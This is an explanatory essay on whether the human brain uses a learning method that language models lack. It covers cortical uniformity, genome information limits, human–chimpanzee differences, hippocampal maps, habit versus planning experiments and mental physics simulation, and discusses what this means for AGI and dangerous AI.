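# Whether the human brain has a mechanism that AI systems lack, and whether dangerous AI needs richer world models

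## What does the claim say, and what does a reader need to know first?

Researchers in artificial intelligence disagree about whether the human brain learns and models the world by some method that today's AI systems lack, and about how much that matters. The argument often begins with how people learn unfamiliar work. Someone operating a new kind of remote-controlled robot will fumble for a while, improve quickly, and handle it fairly well after a few hours. Before an AI system can run the same robot, engineers usually have to do a good deal of development work for that particular robot. In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) uses this example to argue that eight billion people share more or less one brain design, and any of them who wants to learn a trade can work it out.

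Some people conclude from comparisons like this that the brain contains a compact mechanism for learning and modelling the world, and that current AI lacks it. They claim that AI will become fully capable, or truly dangerous, only once somebody finds this mechanism.

The contrast between people and AI systems no longer holds on some unfamiliar tasks. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so players must work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trial and error. Leading models from earlier in 2026 scored 0.5% or less on it, according to R&D World. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nearly all of it under the more favourable of two test conditions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize, which runs the test, had expected people to keep their lead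 in number of moves.

Unlike most jobs, though, the games are closed and deterministic. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models ordinary work from their own research institute, such as graphic design and planning research projects, where a worker must first gather the context. The two best models averaged 65% of the marks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested six models, including the two strongest available in November, and none met the standard the institute sets for its employees. Any account of what AI lacks, if it lacks anything, has to explain both its success in the games and its weaker performance at office work.

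### Four claims in one

The larger claim bundles together four smaller ones, which need different evidence:

1. The human brain has a distinctive mechanism, some way of learning or modelling that accounts for abilities like the robot operator's.
2. Current AI systems lack this mechanism and have nothing that does the same work.
3. Acquiring it is the next step in capability.
4. AI is not seriously dangerous without it.

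The other three claims depend on the first, that the brain has something distinctive. Otherwise, one can easily be true while another is false. A neuroscientist could show that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, runs on one elegant learning rule, but this would not show that AI lacks it, because training might have produced something equivalent inside an artificial network. An AI system might also lack the mechanism and keep improving, with more computing power and engineering making up for it. Byrnes thinks developers are already relying on this substitution, but that it will not fully make up for the missing mechanism.

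Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned for decades that advanced AI could cause human extinction. After AI found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, he argued that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at any task with a definite test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as adding that AI research is one of those tasks. If Yudkowsky is right, present methods could lead to catastrophe whether or not they resemble the brain's.

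"Dangerous AI" here means AI able to cause large-scale harm, either when people use it as a tool or when it pursues its own aims against human control. A missing mechanism could matter a great deal in the second case and hardly at all in the first. A criminal who uses AI to break into a power company supplies the goal and perhaps most of the plan, while an AI acting against its operators would have to supply both itself.

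"Fully capable" is harder to define. Fully capable AI is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which roughly means AI with the range of a human mind. In September 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, both said that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), neither gave a definition or a test. No test is generally accepted. ARC Prize requires the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Byrnes asks whether an AI could write a business plan, found the company and bring it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue with no human help. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up ten very different tasks and would take success at eight as strong evidence of AGI. These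 standards differ greatly in difficulty, and much of the disagreement over whether AGI has arrived is about which one to use.

### How developers make and use a language model

Most of the dispute concerns language models. A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then usually train further by reinforcement learning. Here the term also includes the agents that developers build on it. The network is a large mathematical function, arranged in layers, whose adjustable values are called weights. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, had about 175 billion weights.

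Training begins with predicting the next word in web pages, books, transcripts and whatever other text the developer can get. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns every word, or often word fragment, in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives the example "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", after which "deserved" and "expected" should get a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. A separate program compares the prediction with the actual next word, works out how each weight contributed to the error, and slightly adjusts the weights to make that word more probable. The standard measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave the actual next word. When that word is "deserved", the error is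 about 1.6 if the network gave it a 20% chance, 0.7 at 50%, and zero at 100%.

This is imitation learning, in which the network improves by reproducing what people wrote. If training stopped there, the common description of language models as elaborate autocomplete would be roughly fair, at least as an account of what they are trained to do.

Developers then have people compare the model's answers and adjust it towards the ones those people prefer. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and a score determines how its weights change. A computer can do the scoring when a mathematics problem has a known answer or a program must pass a set of tests. The model produces many attempts, usually with pages of intermediate reasoning, and the training program makes the kinds of steps that led to success more likely next time. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement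 for that model, OpenAI credits years of work on both prediction and reinforcement learning. A model trained by reinforcement learning can find methods that appear in no human text, so an argument that language models can only copy people must also address this kind of training.

Then the developer releases the model, normally with its weights fixed. On a given task, the model can draw only on what training put into the weights and on the material in its context window: the instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, and the results of its own earlier steps. To turn the model into an agent, developers place it in a loop. The model writes a command, such as a web search or a few lines of code. Ordinary software runs the command and adds the result to the window, and the model reads the longer text and writes its next command. A job too long for the window requires notes or summaries.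 The weights don't change during the job, whereas a person's brain changes over a week spent on something new.

How much notes can make up for fixed weights depends partly on the software around the model. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. It scored 98.6% when OpenAI's software also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. The model was the same in both cases, which is a reason to be careful with claims about what language models cannot do.

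### What a world model is

The idea of a world model is older than the field of AI. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the mind carries a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions. A creature with such a model can try out alternatives in its head and respond to situations before they arise. Quanta Magazine (2025) gives the example of a person who knows, without trying it, not to step in front of a moving train.

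From here on, "world model" means an internal representation that a system can use to predict what will happen, including what would follow from its own actions. This requires more than knowing facts. Suppose, for example, that someone's elbow has just knocked a glass off a table.

A system can describe a falling glass using facts that are common in text, such as those about gravitational potential energy, brittle fracture and stress waves. To predict what happens next, it has to start from the specific situation, here a half-full glass a metre above a thick carpet, and work out that the glass will probably survive and the carpet will get wet. To plan, it has to predict the outcome of each of several actions it could take, such as grabbing the glass, sticking out a foot or pulling a laptop clear of the splash, and then pick the action with the best outcome. Engineers call this model-based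 planning. LeCun and Manyika (2026) also discuss its use in chemistry, where a program with a good predictive model could work backwards from a property that a chemist wants to the interventions that would produce it.

People also use their models to imagine how past events could have gone differently. Mitchell (2023), in *AI's challenge of understanding the world*, gives the example of a driver who wonders what would have happened if the car had not stopped in time. She argues that such thinking needs a model of what causes what, because a record of which events tend to occur together does not show what would have happened otherwise.

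The glass example appears in a *New Scientist* feature by Daniel Cossins, which Jiang (2026) adapted into Chinese as *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*. In it, a chatbot asked what happens to the glass gives a short lecture on physics, while a child of five or six says that it breaks. The comparison proves less than it seems to, because a lecture on stress waves also implies that the glass breaks, and the length of an answer is poor evidence about what produced it. A better test would use a scene that no text describes and ask for a prediction or, better still, an action.

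A network might pass such a test with only an implicit world model, which training produces in a network that wasn't designed to have one. In a 2023 interview that Mitchell quotes in The Yale Review, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said that a network that learns to predict text accurately is "learning a world model", because the text depends on the people and things behind it. An explicit world model is a separate component, designed and trained to predict future states, that a planner can query. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist to build systems that have one. Fortune (2026) reports that his company and Fei-Fei Li's World Labs, which also develops world models, have each raised roughly a billion dollars. Engineers can point to an explicit world model in a system's design, but researchers can only infer an implicit one from the system's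 behaviour or from measurements inside the network, so two people may disagree about whether the same language model has one.

Loose use of the term "world model" makes the disagreement worse. In the *New Scientist* feature, Mitchell complains that the term has come to stand for whatever current AI lacks, though nobody has settled what such a model should represent or whether having one would bring general intelligence. The companies' own products support her complaint. World Labs' Marble generates three-dimensional scenes from a text prompt, and Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates scenes that a user can move around in. Both firms call these products world models, but neither is, by itself, an agent that consults its own predictions before it acts, which was the point of Craik's idea. Even for people, the singular "model" may be misleading. Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT,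 told Cossins that human beings "run many different models depending on the context, task and goal", in a passage that MIT News reproduces.

It follows from Mitchell's point that if "world model" means "the thing AI hasn't got", then AI lacks a world model by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. The claim is worth testing only if "world model" refers to an ability that an AI system could turn out to have, such as predicting the result of an action in a new setting.

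### Who believes which parts

Byrnes holds that the brain has a fairly simple core of intelligence, and that language models lack it and will never reach superintelligence. He thinks AI with this core will be so much more dangerous that today's models are a lesser problem. LeCun agrees that language is not enough. In 2022 he and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence". But LeCun expects world models to make AI safer as well as smarter.

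Marcus also thinks that language models lack something essential. According to Simanaitis Says (2025), he thinks the missing pieces are built-in core knowledge and a combination of neural networks with older, rule-based AI. He was already warning the US Senate in 2023 about harm from existing chatbots. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thinks the missing element is continual learning from one's own experience, which he thinks squirrels do as well as people. He regards the prospect of AI succeeding humanity as something to prepare for more than to fear.

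Researchers who expect language models to suffice think these models already have what matters or will acquire it through scale and further training. Those among them who worry about catastrophe think the worry is warranted even without a new mechanism. Byrnes estimates that this camp as a whole is probably more than 95% of the people who work on AI alignment, safety and governance. He says many of them readily grant that the methods might change before superintelligence, but then answer every other question about the future as if the methods won't change.

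## Does the human brain run on one compact learning method?

Byrnes thinks this majority has missed a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", a learning method that human brains use and that nobody has yet discovered. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that the cortex is more or less one learning algorithm repeated across its whole surface, and that it starts out knowing nothing. For readers who doubt this, he adds that the design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome, which is small, and that evolution had little time to add anything complicated after the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split. Yet people with this same brain design invented farming, science, computers and rockets, which have no obvious connection to anything their ancestors did on the African savannah. Byrnes concludes that the design must include a general and fairly simple way of figuring things out, which he expects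 to need little computing power.

Each of these steps could fail separately. The word "simple" can also be misleading, because a method could be the same all over the cortex and still be very complicated, or have a short description and still take researchers a century to find.

### Does the cortex start from scratch?

Byrnes defines learning from scratch in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, a chapter of his introduction to brain-like AI last revised in January 2026. A part of the brain learns from scratch if its early output is no more useful to the animal than random output, and becomes useful only through learning during the animal's life. He says this describes the cortex, the cerebellum, and the striatum, which lies beneath the cortex and helps select actions. Together they make up about 90% of the brain's volume. The brainstem and the hypothalamus, by contrast, work from birth.

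Genes still determine the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each area learns, so learning from scratch is not the old idea of the blank slate. Byrnes allows that a cortex with 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 places would count as learning from scratch. Proof that the cortex learns from scratch therefore would not, by itself, prove that it uses a single method.

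One of Byrnes's arguments concerns granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many combinations. The human cerebellum has about 50 billion of them, and many cortical areas have them too. Byrnes thinks these cells connect to nearby inputs at random, and genetically identical fruit flies do have different wiring in a comparable structure. Neurons that receive random mixtures of signals can't do anything useful until they learn which mixtures matter. The argument is good, but it works best for the cerebellum, which Byrnes considers optional for general intelligence because some people without one live independently and hold down jobs.

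### Is the cortex uniform?

In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that every part of the cortex performs the same basic operation. Most of the cortex has six layers and the same vertical groupings of neurons, whether the area handles sight, hearing or movement. Mountcastle suggested that an area is visual because it receives signals from the eyes, rather than because its circuits are specially built for seeing.

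Mriganka Sur and colleagues tested something close to this in ferrets. On one side of the brain in newborn animals, they removed the areas that fibres from the eye normally connect to and cut the auditory input to the relay that serves the auditory cortex. Fibres from the eye grew into that relay, so the auditory cortex received visual signals. Many of its neurons came to respond to edges at particular angles, as neurons in the visual cortex do. The researchers then trained the ferrets, using the intact side of the brain, to go to one spout for a sound and another for a light. When the ferrets were shown a light that only the rewired side could detect, they went to the spout for light. However, their vision on that side was poorer than normal, and the neurons were arranged in a less orderly way.

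People who are blind from birth or early childhood provide similar evidence. Their visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille, and this activity seems to help them read. When Leonardo Cohen and colleagues disrupted it with magnetic pulses in 1997, blind readers made more mistakes, but sighted people identifying raised letters by touch did not. Another woman, blind from birth, lost the ability to read Braille after strokes damaged her visual cortex on both sides.

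The neuroscientists Tamar Makin and John Krakauer reviewed the classic cases of this kind in 2023 and argued that blindness or injury strengthens capacities the cortex already had, rather than giving it new ones. If they are right, the cases are weaker evidence that the cortex can learn any function. But the cases would also imply that everyone's "visual" cortex can handle some touch and language, which fits Mountcastle's hypothesis fairly well.

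There is plenty of anatomical evidence against uniformity. Some parts of the cortex have three layers and some have more than six, and in 2016 Matthew Glasser and colleagues distinguished 180 areas. Byrnes treats such differences as different settings of one algorithm. He points out that three-layer cortex shades gradually into six-layer cortex. If the two ran unrelated programs, he argues, the intermediate forms should not work, just as a program halfway between one that sorts lists and one that solves logic puzzles would be useless. This is suggestive, but "one algorithm with different settings" could describe very different areas. The claim would be more convincing if somebody specified in advance which differences between areas would refute it.

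Brain damage shows how specialised adult areas are. Damage to parts of the temporal lobe can leave a person able to see an object but not recognise it. *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians* retells the case of a patient who examined a glove and guessed that it might be a purse for coins of five sizes. But a uniform cortex could also become specialised through learning. Readers of quite different scripts have a patch of cortex for written words in nearly the same place, and writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for evolution to have built an area for it.

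Newborns are a better test, because they have had little time to learn. In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) notes that human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, and that monkeys raised without ever seeing a face prefer faces when they first see them. *Complex computation from developmental priors* adds that human fetuses recognise face-like shapes in the womb.

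Byrnes replies that the cortex may play no part in these early abilities. The brainstem has its own visual system, which in mice includes a detector for approaching birds wired directly to a circuit for running away. He also distrusts some of the infant research. Two respected books present it as established fact that newborns copy an adult who sticks out their tongue, but newborns also stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and bursts of music. And a three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds to learn. These objections to the infant evidence are fair, but they show only that his hypothesis is still possible. To confirm it, researchers would have to show which part of the brain produces each early ability, and they have rarely done so.

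In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Marblestone, a former Google DeepMind neuroscience researcher, whether the cortex has a universal learning algorithm. He answered that "we don't know". He suspects that AI researchers have neglected the brain's training signals. In his essay *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* (Asterisk), he describes innate rewards for play, exploration and attention to faces and voices, which steer a young animal towards what its species needs to learn. A 2023 study of the mouse brain found a disproportionate share of its cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, the regions beneath the cortex where Marblestone and Byrnes place the source of these signals. The finding is indirect evidence for their view at best, since those regions also regulate hunger, temperature and hormones and would need many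 kinds of cell anyway.

If Marblestone is right, the cortex might use a fairly ordinary learning method guided by exceptionally good training signals. AI would then lack not a single mechanism but many specific signals that evolution assembled piece by piece.

### How much can the genome hold?

DNA has four letters, so each position can carry two bits of information. The human genome has about 3 billion positions, so it can hold about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. *Lost in translation* compares this to the content of an old compact disc. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Recording only whether each synapse is "weak" or "strong" would take one bit per synapse, or 100 trillion bits in total, about 17,000 times what the genome can hold.

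A complete wiring list would be longer still, because each entry would have to identify the neuron at the other end. Identifying one neuron among 10 billion takes about 33 bits, so 100 trillion connections would need some 3,300 trillion bits, or more than half a million genomes. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) puts the shortfall for the cortex at five to six orders of magnitude. By contrast, the genome of the worm *C. elegans* could store the whole wiring diagram of its 302 neurons about two thousand times over.

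The human genome therefore cannot list the brain's connections and must instead contain rules for growing them. Such rules can also carry knowledge, as an experiment by Shuvaev and colleagues demonstrates, so the brain need not start out knowing almost nothing. The researchers trained a network with about 600,000 weights to read handwritten digits, and a far smaller one, with about 2,000 adjustable values, to act as its genome. Given the labels of any two neurons in the large network, the small one produced the strength of the connection between them. The researchers alternated between the two, training the large network a little, fitting the small one to the result and rebuilding the large one from it.

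A large network built entirely from the small one's output read 94% of digits correctly before any training of its own, compared with about 10% for random weights and 98% after full training. When the information was compressed more than a thousandfold, the untrained network still read 79%. In a harder test with photographs, the inherited weights gave the network a head start but did not make it learn faster. A network initialised to read digits also learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than a random one. The human genome would need far more than thousandfold compression. Even so, the experiment shows that a small genome doesn't imply that the cortex starts out empty.

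The calculation also doesn't show that the brain's method is simple. It gives an upper limit, and 750 megabytes could hold several hundred long novels. Much of the genome has no known function or serves the rest of the body, so the brain's share is smaller, but nobody knows by how much. *Evolution could encode the brain in DNA* raises the further difficulty that a complicated design may need very few new bits if evolution can copy and rearrange existing parts.

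The same mismatch exists in AI. *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design* observes that the code that trains a network usually contains much less information than the weights it produces. GPT-3's weights take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, hundreds of times the capacity of the human genome, while its training method fits in a few files. One would therefore expect a short recipe to produce an enormous result whether the brain has an unknown method or one much like those already in use.

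### What separates humans from chimpanzees?

The human and chimpanzee lineages split roughly six or seven million years ago, recent by evolutionary standards. Byrnes infers that whatever humans have gained since cannot be very complicated. Zador goes further and finds no evidence that the human brain relies on any fundamentally new principle that a mouse brain lacks. Marblestone told Patel that a tiny number of genes probably accounts for the difference, and compared it to the small change in code that turns a six-layer network into an eight-layer one.

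All this makes a complicated, uniquely human mechanism unlikely, but it also raises a problem for Byrnes. If chimpanzees and even mice have the same learning method, the method is not enough to produce science or rockets, and something else has to explain why only humans have produced them.

One possible explanation is the number of neurons. Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who developed a way of counting neurons by dissolving brain tissue, found about 16 billion in the human cortex, more than twice the number in a chimpanzee's. On this view, people have an ordinary primate brain with more neurons. Byrnes can accept that, since more neurons are on his own list of ways to improve a brain-like AI. But researchers who expect bigger language models to keep gaining abilities make much the same argument about them. If adding neurons to an ape's brain made it capable of science, scaling up might do the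 same for a method that looks unimpressive at a smaller scale. The number of neurons can't be the full explanation, though, because the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion in its cortex.

The other candidate is culture, including language. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years but has farmed for only about 12,000. People had the modern brain design long before they invented farming or science, so the design alone cannot explain when these appeared. In a conversation with Marblestone about the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work, Patel brought up a bean that is poisonous unless the cook follows a ten-step procedure. One person is unlikely to work out that procedure, but communities find it by trial and error over generations, and each child learns it from adults.

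A 2007 experiment supports the emphasis on learning from others. Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged two and a half. The two groups performed about equally on problems of space, quantity and cause, but the children were far better at learning a solution by watching someone else. Two-year-olds are at the start of their development, however, so the test cannot show how much of an adult's reasoning comes from culture and how much from later brain growth.

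Quintin Pope applies the cultural explanation to AI in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* He argues that human abilities grew rapidly for reasons specific to evolution. An animal's genes do not record what it learned, so most of its discoveries are lost when it dies. Once people could pass on much of what they knew, knowledge accumulated, which could happen without any new learning method in the brain. A language model receives much of that knowledge during training, so it may not go through a comparable leap.

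Byrnes has a good reply, which is that children can create languages. Deaf children in Nicaragua had no shared sign language until schools opened for them in the late 1970s, where they developed one with a full grammar. They could not have copied it from adults, because no adult knew it. Brains are the only possible original source of culture. But the Nicaraguan case also shows that contact with other deaf children matters. Deaf children who grow up among hearing relatives invent gestures with some structure but not a full language, and in Nicaragua the younger children made the older children's signing more systematic.

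Culture therefore doesn't remove the need for an unusual learner, but it changes what farming and rockets are evidence for. A very large number of brains produced them, in contact with one another over thousands of years, with writing for the last part. No single brain has ever done anything similar in a few decades without teachers.

### Did evolution do the pretraining?

People often object that comparing a child with an untrained network is unfair because evolution has already trained the child. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes evolution as an algorithm that compresses ancestors' experience into the genome, losing detail in the process. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) lists this inheritance as one of several reasons people seem to learn from so little data.

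Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, answers that the genome is far too small to contain trained weights, which take up terabytes in a leading model. He thinks evolution found good settings and training signals, while the equivalent of training the weights still happens within a lifetime. He puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, but at two bits per letter it is about 0.75 gigabytes, which strengthens his point. Byrnes also rejects the phrase "evolutionary pretraining", because it suggests that the cortex can produce useful behaviours from the start.

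They are right that babies do not inherit anything like a trained language model, but a weaker form of the objection survives. Over hundreds of millions of years, evolution tried out an immense number of brains and kept the ones that learned the right things. Whatever it found may be compact and still take engineers a long time to find again, just as a ten-character password is short but hard to guess. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* makes this point about innate drives, arguing that something like curiosity may be easy to rediscover but the rest would probably take a good deal of computing.

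### Is the brain simpler than a language model?

Byrnes thinks a method that learns from scratch practically has to be simple, because it can rely only on regularities that hold almost everywhere, such as that patterns recur and that things are made of smaller things. Humans worked out quantum mechanics, which is unlike anything their ancestors encountered. He can imagine a learner with a few general principles eventually doing this, but not a complicated system of special-purpose parts.

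The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt commented on *Foom & Doom 1* that the brain seems to him "way more complex than LLMs". He thinks a 30-page guide could convey much of the core of a modern language model, yet the field needed many years of research to get from that core to today's systems. So even if the brain's core is simple, researchers who discover it might still need many years to build capable systems from it.

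People who disagree about this are partly counting different things. Someone who counts every cell type, reward circuit and cortical area will find the brain much more complicated than a language model's training code. Byrnes wants to count only what intelligence requires, and he notes that infants sometimes recover fully from brain damage, which suggests that not all the innate detail is essential. That is reasonable, but nobody can yet say which parts intelligence requires. Neural Networks and Deep Learning's *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?* cautions against ruling out a simple explanation just because the brain's activity looks complicated, and gives natural selection as an example of a simple idea behind enormous diversity. This is a reason to keep looking for a simple method, but it doesn't show that one exists.

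### What does an existence proof establish?

Byrnes calls the human cortex an existence proof. In one sense this is indisputable. Brains can learn trades, found companies and do science, so some physical process can do these things. Anyone who thinks machines never could has to explain what is special about neurons.

Byrnes also wants it to prove that there is a very different learning algorithm nobody has discovered yet, and this part of the argument depends on our ignorance of how the cortex works. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of incompatible theories of what the cortex's layers do, and the simulations based on them are toy models. He argues that if one of the theories were correct and complete, people could turn it into a program that sees, talks and reasons.

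But a correct theory of the cortex might produce nothing impressive until somebody ran it at a huge scale, with suitable training signals and years of experience. Researchers popularised backpropagation, the procedure that works out each weight's share of an error, in 1986. For about 25 years most of what they built with it was small and easy to dismiss, but it now trains language models. The brain almost certainly doesn't use backpropagation as computers perform it, but its method might not be better. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, the more biologically realistic alternatives that researchers have proposed do not match backpropagation on large AI workloads.

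In a comment on the same article, Byrnes grants that one rival account "hangs together". On this account, the brain could be something like a language model with 100 trillion weights, and its size could explain both its abilities and its quick learning. He rejects it because the cortex's circuits look nothing like a language model's layers, and because people keep learning throughout life, do not learn by true imitation, and plan with a model of the world.

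## How does the brain model the world?

Byrnes's claim that people plan with a model of the world is easier to test than his claim about a single learning method, because planning and habit sometimes lead to different choices. Psychologists began looking for such cases in rats about a century ago.

### Maps in the brain

Rats can apparently learn the layout of a maze without any reward, and use it once they have a reason to. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let hungry rats wander through a maze once a day with no food at the end. On the eleventh day they put food there, and by the next day these rats were making about as few wrong turns as rats that had found food every day. The result counted against the view, held by many psychologists of the 1920s, that a rat learns a maze as a series of turns, each strengthened by the food that follows.

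In 1946 Tolman and two colleagues trained rats to reach food by a roundabout path, then blocked it and opened 18 others that fanned out from the same area. About 36% of the rats took the path that led closest to where the food had been. Tolman called what the rats had learned a cognitive map. But a lamp hung near the food, so some of them may simply have run towards the light, and later repetitions had mixed results.

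In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky found a possible physical basis for such a map in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe. The hippocampus contains place cells, each of which fires mostly when the rat is in one spot. In 2005 a group led by May-Britt and Edvard Moser described grid cells in a neighbouring area. Each grid cell fires at many spots, which form a regular triangular pattern across the floor.

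A model that an animal can plan with has to represent places where the animal isn't, as well as its current position. Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, looked for such activity in four rats, recording from as many as 250 cells at once. The rats searched a two-metre-square arena with 36 small wells. They had to find chocolate in an unpredictable well, then return for more to a "home" well that changed each day. Once the researchers knew which cells fired in which places, they could work out from the firing alone what location the cells represented.

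When a rat paused, its place cells often fired in a sequence that traced a path across the arena in about a tenth of a second. When the rat was away from the home well, these paths ended there more often than anywhere else. They also matched the route the rat was about to take better than the one it had just taken. This held even in the first 19 trials of each day, when every combination of starting point and home well was new, so the rat could not have been replaying an earlier trip between the same two points.

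In *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space*, rats saw food delivered to a part of a maze they had never entered, and while they rested, their place cells fired in sequences that ran through it. The recordings don't establish that the rats were imagining their route, or that the sequences caused their choice. Reviewers asked for more cautious wording because the sequences ran backwards as often as forwards, which would be odd if they represented a plan. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* reports that animals can manage some new routes with the hippocampus disabled, although damage to it impairs navigation in many other experiments.

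*Goal-oriented representations in the human hippocampus during planning and navigation* reports that routes converging on one goal produce more similar patterns of activity in the human hippocampus than routes that diverge, even when the routes overlap by the same amount. The brain may also use its mapping system for things other than space. In 2016, Alexandra Constantinescu and colleagues taught people about cartoon birds that differed in neck and leg length. When people imagined a bird changing shape, brain scans showed a grid-like signal, as if they were moving across a map with neck length on one axis and leg length on the other.

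Rats have this ability too, so it can't by itself explain human science. Researchers have also found map-like structure inside language models.

### Planning and habit in the same person

People can have a model of the world without using it. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a game in which habit and model-based planning lead to different choices. In each round, the player first picks one of two symbols, A or B. A leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue one 30% of the time; with B, the odds are reversed. On either screen, the player then picks between two options, each with some chance of paying money. Those chances change slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

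Suppose the player picks A, lands on the blue screen against the odds, and wins. A player acting on habit would tend to pick A again, because A led to a reward. A player who plans is more likely to switch to B, because B leads to the blue screen more often. If the win raises the player's estimate of the blue screen by 10 cents, A becomes worth 3 cents more (30% of 10) and B becomes worth 7 cents more. When the player reaches the expected screen and wins, habit and planning both favour repeating the first choice, so only the unlikely transitions distinguish them.

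Seventeen people each played 201 rounds. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as habit predicts, but this depended on whether the transition had been a likely one, as planning predicts. Daw and colleagues then gave each first choice a combined value:

combined value = *w* × planned value + (1 − *w*) × habit value

The median weight on planning (*w*) that best fitted people's choices was 0.39, which leaves 0.61 for habit. Individuals varied a good deal. The effect of reward was clear in 14 of the 17 people, and the sign of planning was clear in 10.

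Brain scans of the players showed that activity in the ventral striatum, which tracks the difference between expected and actual rewards, reflected values from both habit and planning. Neuroscientists had expected it to reflect habit alone. Planning contributed more to the signal in people whose choices showed more planning. This counts against the view that separate parts of the brain handle habit and planning.

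The 39% may depend on how the game is designed and explained. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that the original game gave players little incentive to plan, and uses data from a newer version that rewards planning more. In 2020 Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare explained the game to players more fully and found that they planned nearly all the time, which suggests that some of the apparent habit had been confusion about the rules. Still, *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats* reports that in much of the later research, a mixture of habit and planning with a learned model explained people's choices better than either alone.

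### Do people run physics simulations in their heads?

Most everyday predictions, such as whether a pile of plates will topple, are far more complicated than calculating the planned value in Daw's game, which takes one line of arithmetic. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) proposed in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* that people make these predictions with something like a video game's physics engine, which applies simple physical rules to move a scene forward in tiny time steps. Because people see a scene imprecisely, the mental version would run several times from slightly different starting points and combine the results.

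To test this, the researchers showed 13 people 60 towers of ten blocks and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, whether each would fall. They also simulated the same towers repeatedly in a physics engine. Before each run, they shifted the blocks at random, typically by about a fifth of a block's shorter side, and allowed for a force about as strong as a light tap. The prediction for each tower was the average share of its blocks that fell. These predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with people's average ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. Without the random shifts, the correlation was only 0.64.

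People judged just 66% of the towers correctly. Their mistakes are the most persuasive evidence for the theory, because any accurate method would also get the right answers they got. One tower stood, but almost any small shift would have brought it down. Both people and the noisy simulation rated it among the least stable.

With few changes, the same model also predicted which way people thought a tower would fall and how they accounted for heavy and light blocks. In the hardest test, people imagined somebody bumping a table and judged whether more red or more yellow blocks would end up on the floor. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with people's judgments when they did not know the direction of the bump. Rules based on a tower's height and other geometric features did worse in every test. Battaglia and colleagues estimated from the variation in each person's answers that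 people ran only about three to seven simulations per judgment.

In *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models*, Davis and Marcus (2015) argue that simulation is at most a small part of how people reason about objects. Anyone can tell that an eel in a closed tank will stay there, without knowing how eels swim. A simulation would have to generate possible ways of swimming and test them all, whereas the rule that things in closed containers stay inside gives the answer immediately. Davis and Marcus also cite an experiment in which people watched a ball bounce around a table and guessed which of two targets it would reach first. Their answers generally matched those of a noisy simulation. But when the layout guaranteed that the ball would reach one target first, whatever its path, people saw the answer much sooner than the simulation predicted.

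People also get simple physics badly wrong. Asked to draw the path of a pendulum's weight after someone cuts the string, they often draw the wrong kind of curve, yet they do well when asked to place a bucket to catch it. People also misjudge how far a glass must tilt before it pours. If a narrow glass and a wide glass are equally tall and filled to the same level, the narrow one must tilt further. Of 20 people who answered without picturing the glasses, 19 got this wrong, while people who imagined tilting them did much better. So mental simulation seems real and useful here, but people don't reliably use it when it would help.

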